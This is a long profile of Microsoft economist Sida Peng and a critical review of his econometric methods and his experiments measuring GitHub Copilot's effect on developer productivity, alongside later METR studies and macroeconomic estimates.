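# Sida Peng: an economist at Microsoft and his research on AI and productivity

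## Education, career at Microsoft and collaborators

Sida Peng is an economist at Microsoft who studies how AI tools change the output of the people who use them. He is best known as the first author of *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), which reports an experiment in which programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a task in 55.8% less time than programmers without it. He also co-wrote a later study of field experiments on 4,867 developers at three companies, where developers who used Copilot completed about 26% more pull requests (finished pieces of code submitted for review). His other papers on AI cover office work, open-source software, privacy law and the market for AI models. A different Sida Peng researches computer vision at Zhejiang University.

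GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant from GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and share code. In the experiments of 2022 and 2023, it only suggested code as programmers typed, and they could accept or ignore each suggestion. Unlike the coding agents of 2026, it did not carry out tasks on its own. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which also comes up in Peng's work, is a separate assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software.

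*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, ranks the first result as the most-repeated productivity number in the material it covers, even though it comes from one exercise with 95 developers. The review credits the measurement to GitHub's researchers, which is slightly inaccurate because Peng worked for Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, and one of his three co-authors was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

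### Training and posts

Peng earned three degrees from the University of Virginia in 2011, a B.S. in mathematics, a B.A. in economics and an M.S. in statistics, and a Ph.D. in economics from Cornell in 2017. Francesca Molinari chaired or co-chaired his doctoral committee, according to *Molinari CV* (Molinari, 2026). She is an econometrician, an economist who develops statistical methods, and much of her work is about what researchers can conclude when the data are too incomplete to give a single answer. In 2021 she and Peng published a paper with Qiyu Li and Ilya Molchanov on regression when the researcher knows only that an outcome lies within a set, as when a survey records income in brackets.

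Peng joined Microsoft in 2017, the year he left Cornell, as a "Research Economist" in the Office of the Chief Economist, according to his CV of 29 June 2020. His undated personal profile, Microsoft Research's *Sida Peng*, gives the same title but is most likely out of date. The programme for a June 2025 conference talk, AI Con USA's *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2025), lists him as "Sr. director of economics", as did the company's economics group page, Microsoft Research's *Microeconomics*, in September 2026. His stated interests have also shifted, at least for some audiences. His speaker biography, AI Con USA's *Sida Peng*, includes artificial intelligence, while the group page still lists networks, high-dimensional statistics and causal inference.

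Peng's CV places the Office of the Chief Economist inside Microsoft Research, the company's research laboratories. The group page instead describes one group of economists, some from Microsoft Research and some from the Office of the Chief Economist, and lists Peng with the latter. The distinction matters because the office has commercial duties. According to Microsoft's profile of Michael Schwarz, the chief economist who runs it, the office mainly forecasts demand, helps set prices and discounts for products such as Windows and the Azure cloud service, and designs marketplaces. So when Peng studies what Copilot does for programmers, he is measuring a product that his employer sells, and his office advises on the pricing of such products. The job also brings him close to data and product teams that an outside academic would have to negotiate access to.

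### Measuring who influences whom

Before he turned to AI, Peng worked mostly on statistical methods. In *Heterogeneous Endogenous Effects in Networks*, Peng (2017) studied networks in which people influence one another by different amounts, and suggested several uses for a method that could find the influential people. For instance, a political candidate could court a few online opinion leaders instead of advertising to every voter, and an anti-smoking programme could start with the teenagers whom others copy.

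The usual model of such influence is

$$d_i = x_i\beta + \lambda \sum_{j \in N_i} d_j + \epsilon_i$$

Here $d_i$ is what person $i$ does: whether she joins a programme, say, or how much code she writes. $N_i$ is the set of her neighbours in the network, $x_i$ stands for her own characteristics, $\beta$ for their effect, and $\epsilon_i$ for everything the researcher does not observe. A single number, $\lambda$, measures influence, and it is the same for everybody. It follows more or less mechanically that the best-connected person is the most important one. Peng (2019), in the revised *Heterogeneous Endogenous Effects in Networks*, replaces that number with one for each person:

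$$d_i = x_i\beta + \sum_{j \in N_i} \eta_j\,d_j + \epsilon_i$$

Neighbour $j$ now has her own rate of influence, $\eta_j$, which may be zero for many people. In one of Peng's simulations, five people have a rate of 0.5 and everyone else has a rate of zero. In a network of 500, the average rate is then 0.005, so a researcher who estimated only the average could easily conclude that nobody influences anybody.

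Estimating the second equation is hard, partly for reasons of arithmetic. A network of 500 people has 500 unknown rates of influence, plus the effects of personal characteristics, and only 500 observations. Ordinary regression has no unique answer in that situation. Peng assumes that only a small fraction of people are influential and uses LASSO, a form of regression that chooses the coefficients to minimise

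$$\text{squared prediction errors} + \text{penalty} \times \sum_j |\eta_j|$$

LASSO penalizes every non-zero coefficient, so it sets most of them to exactly zero and keeps only those that improve the predictions by more than the penalty. The people whose coefficients remain non-zero are the estimated influencers.

Circularity is also a problem. If Ann and Beth are neighbours, each one's decision affects the other's, so their similar behaviour does not show how much each influences the other. Peng addresses this with an instrumental variable, which changes Beth's behaviour and can affect Ann only through that change. He uses the neighbours' own characteristics as instruments. He first uses LASSO to predict each person's behaviour from their own characteristics and those of their neighbours. He then runs LASSO again with these predictions in place of the neighbours' actual behaviour. Because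 LASSO's penalty pulls estimates towards zero, he corrects for this, which lets him calculate a margin of error for each person's estimated influence.

The method fails on some networks. If two people have exactly the same neighbours, it is impossible to tell from the neighbours' behaviour which of the two they are following.

Peng tested this approach on data from villages in Karnataka, southern India, where a microfinance organisation offered women loans of about 10,000 rupees (roughly $200) at an annual rate of about 28%. The lender had asked selected villagers, such as teachers and shopkeepers, to spread the word. Surveyors had separately asked people about their ties to others, including whom they visited, borrowed from and went to temple with. By the stricter of Peng's two criteria, visiting ties carried influence in 54% of the villages and temple-going ties in none. The lender's chosen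 messengers were only slightly better than a random pick. They made up 17% of the households that the strict criterion identified as influential, against 11% of all households.

The reliability of the village results depends on the instrument, the number of rooms per person, which is a rough measure of wealth. The instrument is valid only if a neighbour's wealth affects a woman's decision to join the programme solely through the neighbour's own decision to join. Peng calls the variable "arguably" exogenous, but his argument concerns other traits of the same household, such as education and career. A rich neighbour might lend a woman money so that she doesn't need the programme. The survey asked villagers whom they would turn to for a loan, but only for 50 rupees for a day, so it can't show whether this happened.

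### From observed data to experiments

Peng's 2020 CV lists other work on separating cause from correlation. That year he published a paper on covariate balancing with Yang Ning and Kosuke Imai in *Biometrika*, a statistics journal. If the people who take a training course are younger and better educated than those who do not, a researcher can estimate each person's propensity score, the probability that someone with those characteristics takes the course, and use it to reweight the two groups until they have similar characteristics. The paper deals with cases that have very many characteristics to balance. This kind of reweighting cannot balance a characteristic that nobody recorded.

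Peng also wrote a more applied paper with Donald Kenkel, Michael Pesko and Hua Wang on how health warnings and other regulation of electronic cigarettes affect consumer welfare, or how well off buyers are. The *Sida Peng* entry in Causal Claims, a database of economics papers, dates a version to 2017, and his 2020 CV lists the paper as forthcoming in the *Journal of Health Economics*.

In 2020, Peng was still working with Molinari and two other economists, Levon Barseghyan and Matthew Thirkettle, on the project closest to his later work. They were linking data from GitHub to data from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, to study how much effort people put into a social coding platform. The network paper had already used GitHub as an example of a place where programmers contribute more or less depending on what others contribute. Peng was interested in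 programmers' output, and knew the data on it, before Copilot was available to test.

The village study illustrates why an economist with these tools would want experiments. Across 8,375 households, one extra room per person was associated with an 8.2-point lower chance of joining the loan programme. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance from one sample to another, was 1.3 points. Roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.6 to 10.8 points. Intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Yet when Peng also accounts for household size, electricity, latrines, the number of workers and average age, the difference falls to 3.4 points, well outside the interval. This can happen because the interval allows only for chance, not for the other ways in which households with more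 rooms differ from those with fewer.

A randomised controlled trial deals with this by randomly assigning people to a treatment group, which gets the tool, or a control group, which does not. Any differences between the groups' traits, measured or unmeasured, are then due to chance. The standard error indicates how much chance could plausibly affect the result, which can be quite a lot in a small trial. People can also drop out or decline to use what they were offered. The field experiments address the second problem with a method from Peng's earlier work, using the random offer of Copilot as an instrumental variable for actually using it. This is a much better instrument than rooms per person, because a random offer has no connection with a programmer's ability. The idea behind $\eta_j$, that an average can hide large differences between people, also applies to the question of which programmers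 gain most from the tool.

### Co-authors and talks

Peng wrote the 2023 Copilot paper with Eirini Kalliamvakou, Peter Cihon and Mert Demirer. Kalliamvakou has a Ph.D. in computer science from the University of Victoria and is a research advisor at GitHub, where, according to GitHub's *Eirini Kalliamvakou*, her findings inform thinking about the product. Cihon also worked at GitHub, so three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

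The fourth, Demirer, is an economist at MIT's Sloan School of Management who studies what makes firms productive, and he is the only one of the three who also joined Peng on the field experiments. He worked at Microsoft Research, first as an intern and then, around 2020 and 2021, as a postdoctoral researcher, and he discussed that time with Huizinga and Lucier on *Collaborators*, a Microsoft podcast. He also said there that official statistics are too coarse for studying new technologies, so he looks for industry partners that have good data on other firms.

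MIT Sloan's *Mert Demirer* lists six authors for the field experiments: Kevin Zheyuan Cui, Demirer, Sonia Jaffe, Leon Musolff, Peng and Tobias Salz. The paper went to *Management Science*, a peer-reviewed journal. Jaffe, Peng's colleague in the Office of the Chief Economist, earned her doctorate at Harvard in 2015 and joined Microsoft in 2018. Her projects there include research on working from home, according to Competition Policy International's *Sonia Jaffe*. Musolff is at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, and Salz is in MIT's economics department. Only two of the six worked for Microsoft, a different balance from the 2023 paper, although the company still supplied the product and one of the three workforces.

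Peng has tested other Microsoft products with colleagues at the company. Microsoft lists him as a co-author with Benjamin Edelman, James Bono and Roberto Rodriguez on a November 2023 randomised trial of Security Copilot, an assistant for cybersecurity staff.

Peng seems to speak publicly about this work only rarely. On 11 June 2025 he had a 45-minute slot at AI Con USA to present the Copilot experiment. The abstract qualifies the headline result with the caution that faster coding may bring little overall improvement if the code is poor or creates new costs, and it leaves open whether such tools will help senior engineers as well as junior ones. It does not mention AI risk or alignment, and a brief search found no other talk or interview in which he discusses either.

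## The 2022 experiment with freelance programmers

Peng and his three co-authors ran the Copilot experiment between 15 May and 20 June 2022, finishing just before GitHub made the tool generally available. They recruited through Upwork, a website where freelancers find work, and advertised for people experienced in JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. They sent 166 offers, and 95 programmers accepted. After the 95 had signed a contract, the researchers randomly chose 45 to receive Copilot and left the other 50 without it.

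Most participants were between 25 and 34 and came from India and Pakistan, according to *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. Their median income was between $10,000 and $19,000 a year. On average, they had six years of coding experience and coded nine hours a day, so they were working professionals, though not representative of programmers worldwide.

### The task and the clock

An HTTP server is a program that responds when a browser requests a web page. The one in the experiment was a simplified version that never connected to a network. It received a request as a line of text and had to return the contents of a file along with their length, or an error code if the file did not exist, the request was malformed, or the request was for anything other than fetching a page. Everyone started from the same skeleton program and 12 automated tests, which they could read but not alter.

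The Copilot group first watched a one-minute video about the tool. The control group could use any other resource, including web searches and Stack Overflow. GitHub Classroom, a service for setting and marking programming assignments, timed each programmer from the creation of their private copy of the project to their first submission that passed all 12 tests.

Programmers earned more for finishing faster. The payment was $160 for finishing within 30 minutes and fell in steps to $120, $80, $50, $30 and $20, the last for anything over 150 minutes. The advertisement gave about an hour as the longest expected time. It also named Copilot and said that people would do the task "with or without the AI help", so the control group knew that others had the tool. This may have discouraged some of them or made them work harder.

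### The result and its arithmetic

Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71.17 minutes on average and those without took 160.89, so the saving was

$$\frac{160.89 - 71.17}{160.89} = 55.8\%$$

The paper calls this finishing "55.8% faster" and, when it turns to the wider economy, a "55.8% increase in productivity". These are not the same thing. Productivity usually means output per hour, and someone who needs 71.17 minutes for a task gets through

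$$\frac{160.89}{71.17} = 2.26$$

times as many such tasks in an hour as someone who needs 160.89. That is a 126% increase. A true 55.8% rise in output per hour would cut the time for a task by only 36%. The paper's wording therefore understates its own result, and anyone who compares the figure with studies that count output, such as pull requests per week, has to convert it first.

The 95% confidence interval for the time saved is 21% to 89%, or 34 to 143 minutes. That range corresponds to an hourly output between 1.27 and about nine times the control group's. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if Copilot made no difference, is 0.0017. The result is therefore hard to attribute to luck, but 70 finishers are too few to say much about the size of the effect, and the 55.8% estimate is not accurate to a decimal place.

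Copilot may also have helped more people finish the task. The success rate was 78% with Copilot and 70% without it, a difference the paper reports as 7 percentage points. The confidence interval runs from 11 points worse to 25 points better, so the result is consistent with a substantial benefit or with none.

### Problems with the comparison

The average times leave out everyone who failed to finish, 10 people with Copilot and 15 without. Random assignment made the two full groups comparable, but not the finishers. If Copilot helped some weaker programmers finish who would otherwise have given up, the Copilot average includes slow people whose counterparts are missing from the control average, and the real saving is larger than 55.8%. If some people instead quit because they were struggling with an unfamiliar tool, the real saving is smaller. Because more than half of each group finished,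 the researchers could have avoided this problem by comparing the two groups' medians with all 95 people included, counting those who never finished as the slowest, though the paper does not report this comparison.

Four people, all in the control group, took more than 300 minutes. Peng and his colleagues write that their results "remain robust" without these four, but give no new figure. The 35 control finishers took about 5,631 minutes in total, and these four account for at least 1,200 of them. The other 31 therefore averaged at most 143 minutes, which reduces the saving to 50% or less. That is still a large effect, and "robust" presumably means that it stays statistically significant.

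The pay scale may have contributed to the control group's slow times. The last bonus for speed ended at 150 minutes, so programmers who missed it had little reason to hurry. The clock measured elapsed time, so it would have included any breaks for meals or calls from other clients. Control participants who finished took more than 150 minutes on average, while most people with Copilot finished early enough to earn a bonus. Some of the gap could therefore reflect the incentives rather than the tool.

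Another flaw probably biases the result against Copilot. Five people in the treatment group had not completed the sign-up and started without Copilot. If the researchers kept them in the group, as the paper implies, the comparison measures the average effect of being offered the tool, whether or not a person uses it. Economists call this the intention-to-treat effect. Keeping them in is the safer choice, because people who fail to complete a sign-up may differ from those who manage it, but it tends to understate the tool's effect on the people who use it.

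The task itself is a larger worry. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that a very basic HTTP server is unlike most software work and that the model had probably seen much similar code in training. Both points seem right. Most paid programming involves changing a large existing program that other people depend on. Programmers have also published many small web servers online, so a tool that predicts the next lines of code should do unusually well on one.

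Peng and his co-authors chose a standard task because it is easy to time, and they acknowledge that the benefit may differ for other tasks and programming languages. They also did not measure the quality of the code. Everyone who finished passed the same 12 tests, so their programs did roughly the same thing, but the tests could not show whether the code was secure or easy for others to maintain. The researchers note that Copilot could improve quality if it suggests better code than the programmer would write, or reduce it if it makes the programmer less attentive.

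Most of the authors worked for the companies that sell Copilot. The exit survey asked participants for the highest monthly price at which they would still want to hear about the tool's release, and the average was $27.25 among those who had used it and $16.91 among those who had not. The paper reasonably presents this difference as indirect evidence that Copilot helped, but the answers were also useful market research for a company about to launch a product. The design limited how far anyone's interests could affect the result, because assignment to groups was random and software timed and marked the work. Those interests could still have affected the choice of task and of which comparisons to report, and the paper mentions no analysis plan registered in advance.

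### Did beginners gain more?

The abstract suggests that tools like Copilot could help people move into software careers. This suggestion depends on the finding that less experienced programmers gained more, which is much weaker than the main result.

To see who gained, the researchers needed an estimate of the effect for different kinds of people, although each person did the task only once, either with Copilot or without. They used a standard device that replaces each person's time $Y_i$ with

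$$Y_i^* = \frac{W_i Y_i}{p} - \frac{(1-W_i)\,Y_i}{1-p}$$

where $W_i$ is 1 for people with Copilot and 0 for the others, and $p$ is the probability of getting it. If $p$ is one half, a Copilot user who took 70 minutes scores 140 and a control participant who took 160 scores −320. No single score means anything, but the average over many people equals the effect of Copilot in minutes (here, half of 140 minus half of 320, or −90). A regression of the scores on age, experience and so on then estimates how the effect varies with each characteristic. The price is a lot of noise, because the scores swing between large positive and large negative numbers.

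Each extra year of experience reduced the time saved by an estimated 8.23 minutes (standard error 4.36). The p-value of 0.063 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 17 minutes. Programmers who coded for more hours a day gained significantly more (p = 0.017), as did those aged 25 to 44 (p = 0.030), labeled "older" in the paper.

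The regression tested eight characteristics. If there were no real differences, eight independent tests would have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.006 here, and none of the eight p-values is close to that. Peng and his coauthors appropriately qualify the result with "if this result persists in further studies", but later writers have sometimes dropped that condition. Becker and colleagues, for instance, list the paper among the evidence that AI helps less experienced workers most.

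### What programmers believe about their own speed

After the task, the researchers asked the Copilot group how much the tool had helped them, and asked the control group how much it would have helped after showing them a one-minute demonstration. Both groups said 35% on average. The researchers treat this as an underestimate of the measured 55.8%, and it is much further below the 126% gain in output per hour. Since people who had just used Copilot for an hour gave the same average answer as people who had only watched a demonstration, the users' answers may have reflected general expectations more than anything they noticed while working.

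Three years later, Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found an error in the opposite direction. They paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and contribute to. The programmers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks, 246 in all, and a simulated coin flip decided for nearly every task whether AI was allowed. When it was, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude models of early 2025.

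Beforehand they expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed AI had cut it by 20%. In fact the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The two experiments tested different kinds of work, which makes their results less contradictory. Peng's participants wrote a small program from scratch, while METR's worked on huge programs they knew well. Becker and colleagues found larger slowdowns on the tasks that programmers knew best, and they say their results are consistent with big gains on small, new projects. They also found that programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. METR's estimate is based on self-reported times, and its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown could have been slight. The gap between programmers' estimates and the measured results is harder to dismiss.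 Both studies give reason to doubt programmers' own estimates, since Peng's participants underestimated how much AI sped them up and METR's thought it had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

METR tried to repeat its trial with newer tools and ran into a problem that Peng had not faced in 2022. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many programmers no longer wanted to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One person completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition.

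For ten programmers from the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. AI probably helps most with the people and tasks missing from the data, so METR considers the estimated reductions too low and thinks programmers likely gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before.

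METR's next attempts relied on records and surveys. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its own technical staff to estimate that in January 2026 they were completing tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with Claude Code, a coding agent, but described this as a soft upper limit on the real gain. That spring, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately about speed and the value of their work. The median worker reported being three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. One likely reason is that AI makes it easy to do things that were not worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a minor dataset. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

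By November, METR had returned to a design similar to Peng's. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had eight hours to make the same piece of AI training code run faster. However, everyone used AI, and participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. This 1.8-fold speed-up measures the progress from one model to another, so it cannot be compared with Peng's 55.8%.

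### From one task to the whole economy

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* ends by discussing jobs and growth. It says that more than 4.6 million Americans worked in computer and mathematical occupations in 2021 and earned $464.8 billion, roughly 2% of GDP. If the result held for all of them, it "would imply a significant amount of cost savings" and have a notable effect on growth. The paper gives no figure and says it is unclear who would receive the gains.

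Saving 55.8% of $464.8 billion would come to roughly $259 billion, or about 1.1% of GDP. This would be a one-off rise in the level of GDP, spread over the years it took people to adopt the tool. The estimate assumes that everyone in these occupations, including statisticians, spends the whole day on work like the HTTP task. If they spent only a third of their time on such work, the gain would be under 0.4% of GDP. The smaller effect that Peng and others later found in real workplaces would lower it further.

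Faster coding also does not produce a proportional increase in finished software. Peng's co-author Demirer has since studied more than 100,000 GitHub users with Musolff and Yang (2026). They estimate that successive AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, have together raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, projects by 50%, and releases (versions that reach users) by 30%. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, find one cause in data from 718 companies. After a company adopts coding agents, reviewing code takes longer and more of it needs revision, so work waiting for human review builds up. In Peng's experiment, 12 automatic tests checked the code, and there were no human reviewers.

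Peng and his co-authors hoped that AI would make it easier to enter the profession. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, see some effect of AI on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but only small and mixed effects on the labour market as a whole. The essay *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* goes further and argues that the record of software engineering is already enough to reject the idea that AI causes mass layoffs once it becomes capable enough.

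The effect on national productivity was also still small in 2026. Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly to causes that predate generative AI. AI has also raised GDP through spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that data centre construction has added about 0.3% to GDP, or about 0.6% together with the accompanying stock market boom. He excludes productivity gains because the signs of them are "debatable and not large".

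Forecasts differ far more than estimates of the present do. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, expects AI to raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, counting every occupation. The crude extrapolation from the HTTP task produces almost three-quarters of that gain from computer and mathematical workers alone, which is a good reason to distrust it. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two well-known 2024 forecasts that use the same formula but reach very different conclusions because their inputs differ. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, written for an institute that belongs to the AI company Anthropic, instead vary how much mental work AI takes over by 2030. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by then. In their extreme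 scenario, AI does almost half of today's mental work and the economy grows by 15% a year.

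## Field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company

The freelance experiment timed a single small task, so it could not show how much more work a company gets from developers who have Copilot for months. Peng and five co-authors studied this in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), using records of ordinary work from three companies. They estimate that Copilot raised the output of the developers who used it by 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points.

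The companies ran the trials to decide whether and how widely to adopt Copilot, and the economists analysed the data afterwards. Cui and colleagues give this as the reason nobody registered an analysis plan beforehand. Peng (2024) recorded the trials in the American Economic Association's trial registry, under the title *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, on 7 October 2024, about ten months after the last one ended. The entry lists six primary outcomes without ranking them. Nothing on record therefore shows that the economists chose their main measure or statistical method before they saw the results.

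### How the trials ran

Microsoft began its experiment in the first week of September 2022 with 1,746 developers, most of them in the United States. It randomly chose 50.4% of them, some individually and some as whole teams, and invited them by email to sign up for Copilot. Only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and many people may have missed the email. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the figure to 42.5% within two weeks. By then the control group was asking for Copilot too, and in April Microsoft ended the trial early and gave everyone access. Copilot use had differed much between the two groups for only a couple of months.

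Accenture, a consulting and technology services company, ran its trial in Southeast Asia from late July to December 2023. It offered training and asked managers to promote the tool, and more than 60% of the treatment group adopted it. The trial's main weakness was its small sample of 320 developers.

The third company is an anonymous electronics manufacturer from the Fortune 100, the hundred largest American companies by revenue. Its trial included 3,054 developers. The company invited 432 teams in random order, in six weekly waves in September and October 2023. Teams still waiting served as the comparison group, but none waited longer than about six weeks, so the trial had no lasting control group.

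The researchers dropped people who had left or changed organisations, people who had started using Copilot too early and some who were not software developers. This left 1,521 people at Microsoft, 316 at Accenture and 3,030 at the third company, a total of 4,867.

### Pull requests as a measure of output

A developer usually works on a separate copy of the code and saves small changes as "commits". From time to time she "builds" the program, compiling it to see whether it runs. When a piece of work such as a new feature is ready, she submits a pull request. Colleagues review it, and if they approve, the code becomes part of the main project.

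Cui and colleagues count each developer's weekly pull requests, which all three companies already record. The authors argue that the typical size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company. But a count doesn't measure the value of the work, and it is noisy. Microsoft's developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week before the trial, and in 63% of weeks a developer submitted none. A 27% increase there means about one extra pull request a month. At Accenture the average was only 0.13 a week, partly because a pull request there changes a client's live software and has to pass several rounds of review.

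### From the offer to the effect of use

The keenest programmers may have signed up first, so the researchers use the random offer as an instrumental variable for actual use, in the regression

$$y_{it} = \beta D_{it} + \mu_i + \gamma_t + \epsilon_{it}$$

$y_{it}$ is the number of pull requests by developer $i$ in week $t$. $D_{it}$ is 0 until she first uses Copilot and 1 from then on, even if she later stops using it. $\mu_i$ accounts for everything constant about her, such as skill, and $\gamma_t$ accounts for whatever affects everyone in a given week, such as a holiday. $\beta$ is the effect of using Copilot.

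The estimation has two stages. The first predicts $D_{it}$ from the offer $Z_{it}$, which is 1 for the treatment group once the trial has begun. The second relates output to this predicted use, which reflects the lottery and not anyone's enthusiasm. In the simplest case the calculation reduces to

$$\beta = \frac{\text{difference in output between the groups}}{\text{difference in use between the groups}}$$

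If the offer raises use by 20 percentage points and average output by 5%, use must have raised output by 25%.

This is valid if the offer affects output only by changing use of the tool. An offer made by email probably meets that condition. At Accenture, managers encouraged their teams to use the tool and may also have paid closer attention to what those teams produced, which could have affected output on its own.

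The result is a local average treatment effect, the average effect on people who took up Copilot because of the offer. It may not apply to those who ignored the offer. Cui and colleagues point out that it could overstate the effect on the whole workforce if the people who stood to gain most responded, or understate it if the people who answer such emails write little code.

The control groups eventually got Copilot too. By January 2024, 75.6% of Microsoft's treatment group and 64.0% of its control group had adopted it, so the original lottery made little difference to who was using the tool. The researchers therefore weight each week by the gap in adoption between the groups, which at Microsoft puts most of the weight on the weeks around March 2023.

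The weighting is sensible, and other economists have used similar methods, but the headline result depends on it. Without it, Microsoft's estimate drops from 27.38% to 10.53% (standard error 24.82). The combined estimate drops from 26.08% to 18.73% (standard error 15.1) and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. A plan registered in advance would have been most useful for this choice.

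### Combining the three estimates

The trials were too different to analyse as one, so the researchers estimated each separately and then averaged the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_e \hat\beta_e/\hat\sigma_e^2}{\sum_e 1/\hat\sigma_e^2}$$

where $\hat\beta_e$ is the estimate from trial $e$ and $\hat\sigma_e$ its standard error.

| Trial | Increase in pull requests | Standard error | Weight | Contribution to the average |
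|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27.38% | 12.88 | 64% | 17.5 |
| Accenture | 17.94% | 18.72 | 30% | 5.4 |
| Third company | 54.03% | 42.63 | 6% | 3.2 |
| Combined | 26.08% | 10.30 | 100% | 26.1 |

The combined standard error is one divided by the square root of $\sum_e 1/\hat\sigma_e^2$. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%, so the trials are good evidence that Copilot helped but leave the size of the effect very uncertain. Only Microsoft's estimate is statistically significant by itself, and Microsoft, which sells Copilot, accounts for nearly two-thirds of the combined result. The third company supplied 62% of the developers but has only 6% of the weight, so the total of 4,867 developers makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

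The intention-to-treat effect, which counts everyone who received the offer, is much smaller. For Microsoft and Accenture together it is 4.66% (standard error 3.56), with an interval from roughly −2% to 12%. This estimate excludes the third company and uses data ending just before the control groups began using Copilot in large numbers.

Most of the gap between 4.66% and 26.08% arises because the offer of Copilot led only some developers to use it. At Microsoft the offer raised output by 3.91%, and the matching estimate for the effect of using Copilot is 22.19%. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that the offer raised the share of people using Copilot by only about 18 percentage points, averaged over those 29 weeks. The same calculation for Accenture gives about 50 points. The rest of the gap comes from choosing and weighting the weeks differently.

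A manager who only makes the tool available can expect something like the smaller estimate at first. Cui and colleagues argue that the larger estimate is a better guide to later effects, because adoption kept rising. That holds if late adopters gain as much as early ones, which the trials cannot show.

The researchers also ignored the lottery and compared how output changed among users and non-users. They found an increase of only 6.24%, with a standard error of 1.72. The estimate is precise but may be biased, because people choose when to start using a tool. It suggests that the true effect could be near the bottom of the experimental range. At Accenture alone, however, the same method gave 52.65%, far above the experimental estimate, so the bias may not always be in the same direction.

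The main result excludes an earlier trial at Accenture, which began in April 2023. Accenture abandoned the trial after 42% of the participants lost their jobs in a large round of layoffs, and Microsoft did not keep full records of who used Copilot. For the 204 developers who remained, the researchers assumed that nobody in the control group had started using Copilot before October. They estimated a 39.18% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 36.78. Including this trial lowers the combined estimate to a 21.34% increase (standard error 9.92), which is still statistically significant. Leaving the trial out is defensible given the missing data, and the researchers report the combined estimate both with and without it.

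*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* has since appeared in *Management Science* with the same 26.08% estimate and standard error. Its online appendix repeats the June 2025 estimates. The published abstract adds a warning that "results vary across experiments". The journal provides data files so that others can check the analysis.

### Code quality and experience

An increase in pull requests would be less valuable if the code were worse. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by 9.88% (3.28), from about 60% to 66%. The number of comments, conflicts with other people's changes and the time to completion did not change significantly. These measures reflect what reviewers noticed at the time, so they would not show whether code proved hard to maintain a year later.

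At Accenture, the number of builds rose by 92%, but the share that succeeded fell by 17%. Developers may have been accepting AI suggestions and compiling the program to see whether they worked. That would not necessarily harm the finished product, but it would make the number of builds a doubtful measure of productivity.

The paper's abstract reports greater gains for less experienced developers. Only the Microsoft data include information on experience. There, pull requests rose by 39% among people with below-median time at the company and by 13% among the rest (p = 0.21 for the difference). They rose by 40% among junior staff and 7% among senior staff (p = 0.13). Commits and builds show the same pattern, but those differences are not statistically significant either. When the researchers instead divided developers into quarters by their earlier output, the least productive quarter gained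 15%, the next 53%, and the top two 31% and 18%, so the gains did not consistently rise or fall with earlier output.

The intention-to-treat estimates do show significant differences, but these partly reflect who took up the offer. They also include an 8% fall in pull requests among senior developers. If take-up among them was near the average, Copilot would have had to cut the output of those who used it by more than 40%, which is hard to believe given the 7% gain in the main analysis. The difference in adoption is much clearer, with 81.6% of the newer staff eventually trying Copilot, against 72.1% of the others. The freelance experiment and the Microsoft trial both suggest larger productivity gains for beginners, but neither is conclusive.

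### Why the effect is smaller than in the laboratory

Cui and colleagues offer two reasons why their estimate is so much lower than the freelance experiment's. Copilot suits some coding tasks better than others, and coding is only part of a developer's job, so developers may not spend all the time they save on writing more code.

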